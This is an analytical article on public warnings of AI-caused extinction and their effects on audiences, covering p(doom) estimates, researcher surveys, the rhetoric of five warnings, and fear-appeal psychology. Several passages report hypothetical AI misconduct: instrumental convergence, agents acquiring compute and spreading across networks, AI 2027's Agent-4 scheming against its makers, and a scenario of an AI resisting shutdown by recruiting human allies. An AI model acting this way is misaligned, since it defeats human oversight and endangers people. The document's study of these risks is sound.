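# Public warnings that AI will cause human extinction, and their effect on audiences

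## What the warnings claim and what counts as an effect

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to kill all or nearly all people, or that the chance is high enough to matter. Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners and employees of AI companies have issued such warnings in open letters, books, interviews and resignation posts. Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that would surpass people at practically every intellectual task. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters can study how hearing these warnings affects people, whether or not the forecast is right.

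### Versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95% and that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99.9%. The book's title is conditional, so people who hear only "everyone dies" hear an unconditional prediction.

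More often the speaker gives a probability, which people in the field half-jokingly call p(doom). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his figure with two others: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, with no time horizon, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. These figures are hard to compare because their time horizons and conditions differ. If the risk is the same each year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year.

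Some of the best-known estimates are of the probability of catastrophe, not extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10–25% for something going very badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Both quotations appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, and the numbers regularly appear in lists of p(doom). The lists sometimes give different estimates for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's at 10–20%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50%.

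Other warnings concern loss of control, with or without deaths. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which Chivers (2026) reported under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI said this might look like AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. In a slow variant called "gradual disempowerment", humans lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any single moment of takeover.

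People who expect extinction usually reason as follows. AI companies are close to automating AI research, so AI systems may soon design better AI systems, which would then design still better ones. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason for the claim of imminence, the part of a warning that says how soon the harm will come. Conitzer (2026) wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that current systems make it plausible, but that nobody has a clear framework for predicting where it leads. Developers cannot yet reliably choose the goals of the systems they train. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a very capable system achieve whatever goal it ended up with, an idea known as instrumental convergence. People depend on the same resources, so the system could destroy them without malice, much as a construction project destroys an anthill. The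 first such failure might leave no survivors to learn from it.

People can warn of extinction without thinking it likely. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a rough upper limit for a risk that threatens the species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. An estimate of 10% is a million times higher. Price considers the objection that, by this logic, any sufficiently lurid story would justify stopping anything, and replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His argument explains why a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still warns about it. Whether audiences take such a warning to mean "probably not" or "we are all going to die" is an empirical question.

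### Disagreement among researchers

The most cited evidence on expert opinion is a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of the researchers estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The question comb ​ined extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction.

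A team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and got what looks like the opposite result. In mid-2024 O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI, and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. About 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Karanam, who did most of the sorting, pointed out that a slightly larger group worried about alignment and control. Together, existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) account for at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could fall under several headings.

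The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But each team thinks poorly of the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that demanding a probability treats respondents as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from a "doomer" perspective.

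In reply, AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, notes in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median. The last point is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result, but it is also a reason to doubt how much knowledge the figure reflects. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's. The UCL team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started, and the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of their invitations.

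Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People who estimate the risk quite differently can share this view about policy.

One person can also hold mixed views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. The sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship.

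*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or causes, and only 11% concerned values. Yampolskiy and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the risk near zero, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace, while Yampolskiy expects no second chance. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the field. Still, if the dispute is about the future, listeners cannot settle it by checking facts and have to decide whom to trust.

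### Landmarks, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: Hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling extinction by AI a global priority.
- June 2023: The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, the editorial that provoked Price's essay.
- November 2023: The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- January 2024: Grace and colleagues published their survey of 2,778 researchers.
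- 2025: The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a catastrophic ending.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- July 2026: The AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.
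- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, covered by Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported.

### What a warning can do to its audience

People who argue about whether extinction warnings "work" often have different outcomes in mind. At least seven are worth keeping apart.

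| Effect | What happens | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the warning | Views, searches, news coverage |
| Belief | They think extinction more likely than before | Survey answers |
| Worry | They feel afraid or uneasy about it | Self-ratings |
| Policy support | They favour a measure such as a pause | Polls, survey experiments |
| Political action | They write to a legislator, donate, protest or change their vote | Records of acts; often only stated intentions |
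| Distress | Fear or hopelessness disrupts sleep, work or plans | Clinical scales, interviews |
| Violence | Someone threatens or attacks people or property, partly because of the warning | Police and court records |

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the next, because people drop out at every step. In an invented example, a warning reaches a million people. A tenth of them come to believe it, a tenth of those start to support a pause, and one in a hundred of the new supporters writes to a legislator, which produces 100 letters. A campaigner who reported a million views and a critic who reported that almost nobody did anything would both be accurate.

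Public opinion has gaps of this kind. A 2025 poll cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) found that a majority of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, while most chatbot users in the same poll found the chatbots helpful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is less than the strongest warnings call for.

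Belief and action can move in opposite directions. A fatalist, who is convinced that extinction is certain and that nothing they do will change it, has less reason to write to a legislator than someone who thinks the chance is 50%. Distress is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it might precede either a donation or a breakdown.

Testing whether warnings lead to violence requires a different kind of evidence. If one listener in a million turned violent, an experiment with 2,000 participants would almost certainly miss it, and its average results would look reassuring. A court file can show what one attacker read and wrote, but not how other people reacted to the same words or what the attacker would have done without them.

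### Terms from research on persuasion

A frame is the choice of which side of an issue to stress. A campaigner who wants a pause on AI can talk about extinction, jobs or children and ask for the same law each time. A fear appeal is a message meant to change an audience's beliefs or behaviour by presenting a danger to them, such as the photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. A dry sentence about global priorities can use extinction as a frame without causing much fear, while a message about jobs can be very frightening.

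Efficacy is the audience's belief that a proposed response would work and that they can carry it out. A smoker can at least try to quit, but no reader can alone bring about the coordination among all relevant companies and governments that the treaty proposal quoted above calls for. Campaigners therefore have to offer a smaller step and persuade people that it would help.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country or to rank a list of problems. A voter may think AI is quite likely to kill everyone and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Salience matters to politicians because it affects how people vote, while agreement with a pollster's statement may not.

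In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference beyond chance to the message. Field included such an experiment in his survey of experts. Each expert read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI, and rated the same statements before and after. The method's weakness is that participants read a text they might never have chosen and answer minutes later, so researchers can infer little from the results about what participants will think in a month or do in an election.

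To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert the result into an effect size. A common one is *d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, where the standard deviation describes how widely individual answers spread around their average:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If a message has an effect of *d* = 0.29 on worry, people who saw it score 0.29 standard deviations higher on average than people who did not. On a 100-point worry scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is 5.8 points, for example an average of 55.8 instead of 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message scores above about 61% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. This does not mean that the message persuaded 61% of its readers. If one person were picked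 at random from each group, the one who saw the message would be more worried about 58% of the time.

Small studies can easily miss differences of this size. Researchers need about 190 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.29 from the final scores alone. Field divided 111 experts among four passages, or about 28 readers per passage.

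## How the written warnings are put together

Five warnings from 2023 to 2026 show how much the genre varies. The shortest is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in May 2023. Two months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down the development of advanced AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company that loses control of its AI systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes Yudkowsky's case at book length. Paul Christiano gave the fifth warning aloud in November 2026, when he opened a public lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Journalists, including Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, put his words into print.

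| Warning | Certainty | Imminence | Who dies | Authority | Analogy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | No probability | No date | Humanity, by implication | Hundreds of signatures, including heads of AI companies | Pandemics, nuclear war | A "global priority", with no measure named |
| Yudkowsky in *Time*, 2023 | The obvious result of building superhuman AI under present conditions | No date | Everyone | Two decades of work on the problem | The 11th century fighting the 21st | An indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs |
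| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The authors' best guess, with two endings | Superintelligence in December 2027, mass death in mid-2030 | Nearly everyone at once, in one ending | Forecasting records, a former OpenAI researcher | Forecasting a third world war | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Certain, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | No date | Everyone | Decades of study, endorsements | A global suicide bomb (publisher's phrase) | An immediate halt |
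| Christiano's lecture, 2026 | About 50% for a takeover, if development stays as fast as possible | Three years, with some risk in 6–12 months | Many people, "reasonably likely" | Former head of alignment at OpenAI | An ordinary person trying to stop the US military | Government brakes on development |

### Certainty and timing

The people who signed the 2023 statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no law. The Center for AI Safety kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. The vagueness also made it possible for people with very different estimates of the danger, such as Dario Amodei and Yudkowsky, to sign the same statement.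 Someone who reads only the statement can't tell how worried any signatory is. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", since two dangers can both deserve priority without being equally large.

In *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result was that literally everyone on Earth would die. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the claim in their book and deny that they are exaggerating for effect. The claim is conditional, so the overall risk also depends on how likely anyone is to build such an AI. If superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, and the chance that anyone builds it is 90%, the overall risk is about 86%. If governments could cut the chance of anyone building it to 10%, the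 overall risk would fall below 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to reduce the chance that it is built, and they call the situation "not hopeless" because superintelligence does not exist yet.

Neither text says when extinction would happen. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that the book treats the outcome of building superhuman AI as easy to predict, even though the pace of progress is hard to predict. A forecast without a date is also hard to refute, because there is no deadline by which it must come true.

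The bluntness is partly a persuasion strategy. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes two camps among people worried about AI. Moderates think that a cautious tone keeps universities, companies and governments listening. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, thinks that the public is tired of careful hedging and might respond to a clear case. Alexander notes that each camp sincerely holds its position, but also that it is convenient for each to believe its own style works better. Reading the book can't settle which style works better, because that depends on how audiences respond.

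*AI 2027* is at the other extreme on dates. In the story, AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027 and the best humans at every cognitive task by December. The authors thought progress between these two points could plausibly go five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They have revised their forecasts since. Readers can easily miss the difference between the most likely year and the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably not happen then.

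In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case is useful even if that case is unlikely. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of happening as told. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Readers of *AI 2027* may therefore find the story more likely than its authors do, though the 1983 experiments did not concern AI.

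Christiano gave numbers and conditions. He called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. Constantin (2026) reported Christiano's estimate for the coming year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, the risk in each of the two years after that is about 25%, which fits his remark that much of the danger lies further out. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported a more alarming-sounding estimate, a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. That is an estimate of capability rather than of takeover, since such a system might exist without making the attempt.

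Conditions like these tend to disappear in headlines. Wells's article has the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said", but the words Wells quotes from the opening night are weaker. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about even, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die if one happened. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die. A cause of death can be the most likely one with a probability of only 30%, if each other cause is less likely.

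### Victims, authority and remedies

Christiano said that even if people survived a takeover, they would lose the power to decide their own future. *AI 2027* describes deaths far more explicitly. In its "race" ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, and most people die within hours. Cityview (2025), a Des Moines publication, quoted this passage. In the other ending people survive, but Rodriguez and Cox sum up the alternatives as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

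The speakers also give different reasons to trust them. The 2023 statement relies on the number and standing of its signatories, who include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign it. An executive who calls his own product dangerous can seem unusually credible, or can seem to be advertising how powerful it is, as critics of the warnings say. *AI 2027* cites its writers' records as forecasters, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a page of endorsements, including one from the retired general Jack Shanahan, who writes that he doubts AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration.

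The analogies also imply what people should do. Governments already have treaties and agencies for nuclear weapons and pandemics, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that the world had cooperated successfully against nuclear war and could make the same effort again. The comparisons in *Time* offer no such precedent. Likening a fight against superintelligence to the 11th century fighting the 21st implies that defence is pointless and people can only prevent the fight. The British publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb", which also puts blame on whoever sets it off.

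The proposed remedies range from almost nothing to a reorganisation of world politics. In *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said states should be willing to enforce it even by airstrike. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its writers offered a remedy in July 2026, calling for a deal between the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China, Axios reported. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms now, at least until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The warnings mostly leave ordinary readers to infer their own part in these measures.

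### Time, evil and authority

Apocalyptic rhetoric is speech that presents history as approaching a final catastrophe which the speaker can foresee. The standard account is Stephen O'Leary's *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994). O'Leary, a scholar of rhetoric, asked why predictions of the end persuade reasonable people. His main cases were the followers of William Miller, an American preacher who expected Christ's return in the 1840s, and Hal Lindsey's bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). He found three recurring topics in apocalyptic arguments: time, evil and authority.

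Such arguments present time as moving toward an end, and current events as signs that the final stage has begun. The speaker explains suffering by saying that evil is at its height because it is about to be judged. Since nobody can check a claim about the end of history in the ordinary way, the speaker also needs a special authority, such as scripture, a vision or a calculation. Miller, for example, worked out his date from the Book of Daniel.

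The AI warnings fit O'Leary's account of time well, especially *AI 2027*, where each month's advance leads to the next. They fit his account of evil poorly, because nobody is judged and the suffering has no purpose. In *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would neither love nor hate people. *AI 2027* comes closest to having a villain in Agent-4, an AI that schemes against its makers, but it notes the risk of describing Agent-4 in human terms and compares it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a scenario of Christiano's in which an AI resisting a shutdown would recruit human allies, and ordinary people would not know whether the AI was to blame or a government or company abusing it.

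In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) objects to treating AI as an actor because this draws attention away from the organisations that build and deploy the systems. His description of current AI as narrow, pattern-matching software is out of date, but his point about responsibility does not depend on it. That point applies only partly to these five texts, because Yudkowsky and Soares blame companies and countries racing each other, and the disaster in *AI 2027* follows from decisions in boardrooms and government committees.

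The speakers base their authority on expertise, where Miller based his on scripture, and they invite contradiction. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. It also called its task "impossible" and then carried it out month by month. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) calls this pattern the "self-exemption move", in which a writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. It finds the pattern in optimistic essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and by Amodei. But an honest forecaster who is unsure would write in much the same way, so the wording alone does not show whether a writer is making this move or is simply uncertain.

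### Tragic and comic framing

O'Leary took a further distinction, between tragic and comic frames, from the critic Kenneth Burke. In a tragic frame, the end is fixed and the people who caused it are guilty. Burke's comic frame, which need not be funny, presents people "not as vicious, but as mistaken", and able to recognise and correct their errors. Christina Foust and William O'Shannon Murphy applied the distinction to American press coverage of climate change in *Revealing and Reframing Apocalyptic Tragedy in Global Warming Discourse* (2009). They found both frames, feared that the tragic one would leave readers resigned, and recommended the comic one. Because they studied articles and not readers, the effect on readers was a hypothesis.

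The 2023 statement is comic by this test, because it calls for mitigating the risk, which assumes that people can influence it. Christiano's lecture is also comic. His coin-flip odds assume that nobody slows down, and he hopes that governments will, though he added that the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did.

*AI 2027* has a tragic ending and a hopeful one. Its authors wrote the tragic ending first, then added a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome. The story divides when an oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI system called Agent-4. The evidence against the system is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the tragic "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, so even the disaster results from a mistake that people under pressure might have avoided. Some readers reject the hopeful branch. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*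 calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles."

Yudkowsky's article and the book are harder to classify. Their tone is tragic, because everyone dies, including children, and no defence would work, but their logic is comic, because the catastrophe follows from a mistake that people have not yet made. Which has more effect on readers probably depends on what they already believe about politics. Someone who remembers the treaties against nuclear testing may take the book as a call to action, while someone who thinks that China and the United States will never agree on anything may conclude that extinction is unavoidable.

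Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, judged this kind of warning more severely. They compared three manifestos: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms to marginalised groups. For each, they asked what future it depicted, whom it favoured, what role it gave technology and how much people could change. They called MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", but acknowledged that it leaves a narrow window for international action. They also found the other two deterministic, because each presents the future as settled unless people adopt the author's programme.

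That is a broad use of "fatalistic". A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is not a fatalist, and by the same standard neither is MIRI. Oldenburg and Papyshev have a stronger objection, which is that the choice is binary. *The Problem* tells readers that humanity must be able to switch off AI development worldwide or face extinction, and it says little about partial measures that might reduce the risk.

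### What studies of the discourse can measure

Three manifestos are a small sample, and Barkett's is smaller still, at two essays from late 2024. His analysis is still useful evidence that writers can make an outcome sound inevitable whether they welcome it or dread it. The essays are by Altman and Amodei, who both signed the 2023 statement. Both present powerful AI as the next stage of history and describe extraordinary benefits, while acknowledging the risks.

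Analysis of a text cannot show how readers react to it. Barkett says that his own method can show what an essay does rhetorically, but not whether its audience is persuaded, resists or reads it in some other way. Oldenburg and Papyshev likewise say that they do not know how the ideas in the manifestos they study reach policymakers. A critic who claims that a warning "creates panic" or "breeds despair" and cites only the warning is guessing about its effect on readers.

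Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, came somewhat closer to studying an audience. They used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI into topics, then discussed the topics with AI professionals in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring debates, about how developers create AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Extinction warnings touch on all three. The interviews show how people who work with AI frame it in these terms to assign responsibility or weigh competing priorities, but they are a poor guide to how a nurse or a 15-year-old reacts to a prediction of extinction.

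### The comparison with religion

Apocalyptic rhetoric began in religion, and some critics of AI warnings compare them to religious belief. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen likened the movement behind the warnings to a millenarian cult. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci had made a similar comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), between Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world and the hopes of writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape death by moving their minds into machines. Rehak also finds an apocalyptic undertone in 70 years of announcements that thinking machines were about to change everything.

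Some of the parallels hold. The warnings also describe a small group that foresees what most people miss, a short time to act, and a being far more powerful than humans that will decide their fate. But Geraci was writing about promises of immortality, and the extinction warnings predict the end of the world without promising a heaven after it. In them, believers die along with everyone else, and humans can still prevent the disaster. The promise of paradise appears instead in Andreessen's own manifesto, which takes the opposing side and in which Oldenburg and Papyshev found a faith that free markets and technology lead to abundance.

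A warning that resembles religion can still be true. Astronomers who found an asteroid on course for Earth would also announce a coming end, claim knowledge that most people lack and demand urgent sacrifices. Anyone who doubted them would have to check the orbit to find out whether they were right. Global warming is real, and Foust and Murphy found apocalyptic language in reports about it.

A more serious version of the comparison concerns track records. People who predicted the end of the world have always been wrong, but this is a weaker reason to distrust the next prediction than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Forecasts of smaller events do not have this problem. In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly anticipated American controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but he got many other things wrong. That record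 is better evidence about his judgement than any likeness to William Miller.

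## Theories of how fear changes or blocks action

Campaigners who publish extinction warnings generally hope that worried people will do something about the danger. Psychologists and communication researchers have several theories about when fear leads people to act and when it makes them turn away. Most of these theories are decades older than the AI warnings, and they predict different responses to the same message.

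### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages work and others backfire. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), Witte argued that beliefs about a danger and its remedy can lead people to accept a message, while fear itself leads them to reject it. Two people who put the risk from AI at 20% could therefore react in opposite ways if one is much more frightened.

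*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) says that people first judge how bad a threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they lose interest and the message has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American authorities urged some 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not feel at risk.

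People who feel threatened then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't cover this, they rely on experience and existing beliefs. If they think they can avert the danger, they try to do so, which Witte calls danger control. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. These defensive responses get in the way of action, as in Witte's example of someone who is denying the danger of AIDS and so doesn't ask a partner to use condoms.

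Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act or become defensive. Witte calls the level at which threat starts to outweigh efficacy the critical point. People with high perceived efficacy never reach it, so a more frightening message makes them do more. People who see no workable response reach it immediately. Those in between act on a moderate threat but give up if the threat keeps growing and their perceived efficacy stays the same. A campaigner who makes a warning more frightening could therefore gain support from readers who see a workable response and lose it among those who doubt there is one.

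### One warning with three remedies

In a hypothetical example, a nurse reads the warning "Superintelligence will probably kill everyone within ten years, including you and your family" and finds it believable enough to be frightening. Severity is as high as it can be, and susceptibility is also high because the warning includes everyone. The warning has three versions that differ only in the last paragraph.

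| Last paragraph | Would the response work? | Can the nurse carry it out? | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | She has only her existing beliefs to go on | She has nothing to carry out | Defensive response: she stops reading or decides that the writer is exaggerating |
| A petition for a pause in AI development | Doubtful | Yes, in a minute | She signs if she has some faith in petitions and the danger does not overwhelm her; otherwise a defensive response |
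| An international treaty banning superintelligence | Perhaps, if every major power complied | No | Defensive response, unless she sees a way to help bring the treaty about |

The nurse's efficacy is low in every version. She can easily sign the petition, but it is unlikely to save her, and she has no power to sign the treaty that might. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 10%, and that 100,000 signatures would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point. The whole petition would then lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points, and the average signature would lower it by one in 25 million.

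That gives the nurse herself almost no protection. Across eight billion people, though, it is equivalent to saving about 320 lives, a very large benefit for a minute's work. Witte designed her model around people who protect themselves, so it is of little use for understanding someone who signs to protect others.

A better message might combine the two remedies by telling the nurse that a treaty would work and that signatures would help bring one about. Her sense of efficacy would then depend on whether she expected enough other people to sign. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "collective efficacy" for this kind of belief, that a group can succeed by acting together. It is not one of the four judgements in Witte's model, but it may matter more than self-efficacy for a danger like this one.

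*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, a meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), found that frightening messages worked better when they said the recommended action was effective. Telling people they could carry it out made no detectable difference. This seems to favour warnings that call for a treaty. But most of the messages concerned health, where people can usually take the effective action alone, such as getting a vaccine.

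### Problems with applying the model to AI

Witte also compared her model with research on which technologies people dread. She placed nuclear weapons fallout, reactor accidents and DNA technology among the hazards that combine high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy. Extinction by AI would probably belong there too. She wrote that people who live beside a nuclear reactor might deny the danger, ignore it or join angry protests, and classed all three as ways of controlling fear. A campaigner who wants a government to restrict AI would count protest as a success, so anyone who tests the model on a political danger has to decide beforehand which acts count as dealing with that danger.

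Her account of the aftermath of Chernobyl is easier to apply to AI warnings. European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. The well-known AI warnings focus more on the risk than on protection, and mostly leave readers to work out what they can do themselves.

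*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which introduced a questionnaire about how threatening people find AI, applies Witte's reasoning directly. It holds that people become afraid when they see a serious threat and little way to cope with it, and that they fear the harm a system might do rather than AI itself. That would help explain how someone can find a chatbot useful every day and still fear extinction from AI.

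The model's predictions are plausible, but the evidence for them is patchy. Twenty years after Witte proposed it, none of its 12 formal propositions had unequivocal support, and researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them. The critical point, where someone's sense of threat exceeds their sense of efficacy, is especially hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure both on the same scale. The model also does little to account for what people felt before they saw the message, which matters because some readers of an AI warning have worried for years and others have never heard the idea.

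### Reminders of death

An extinction warning also reminds readers that they will die. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon introduced in 1986, people manage their fear of death by relying on the values of their culture. A nation, a religion or a moral cause gives their lives meaning and the hope that something of them will last. Under the theory, people reminded of death defend those values more strongly, a reaction called worldview defence.

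In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain. Everyone then does a short unrelated task and rates two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will prefer the patriotic essay more strongly than the others do.

The theory predicts that a warning about AI will push people further towards what they already value, whatever remedy the warning proposes. A patriot might become keener for the United States to build superintelligence before China does, and a libertarian might become more hostile to regulation. The Seismic Foundation, which tests campaign messages about AI, has drawn on the theory. But the theory is harder to apply to extinction, which would also destroy the nation or faith through which people hope to outlast their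 own deaths.

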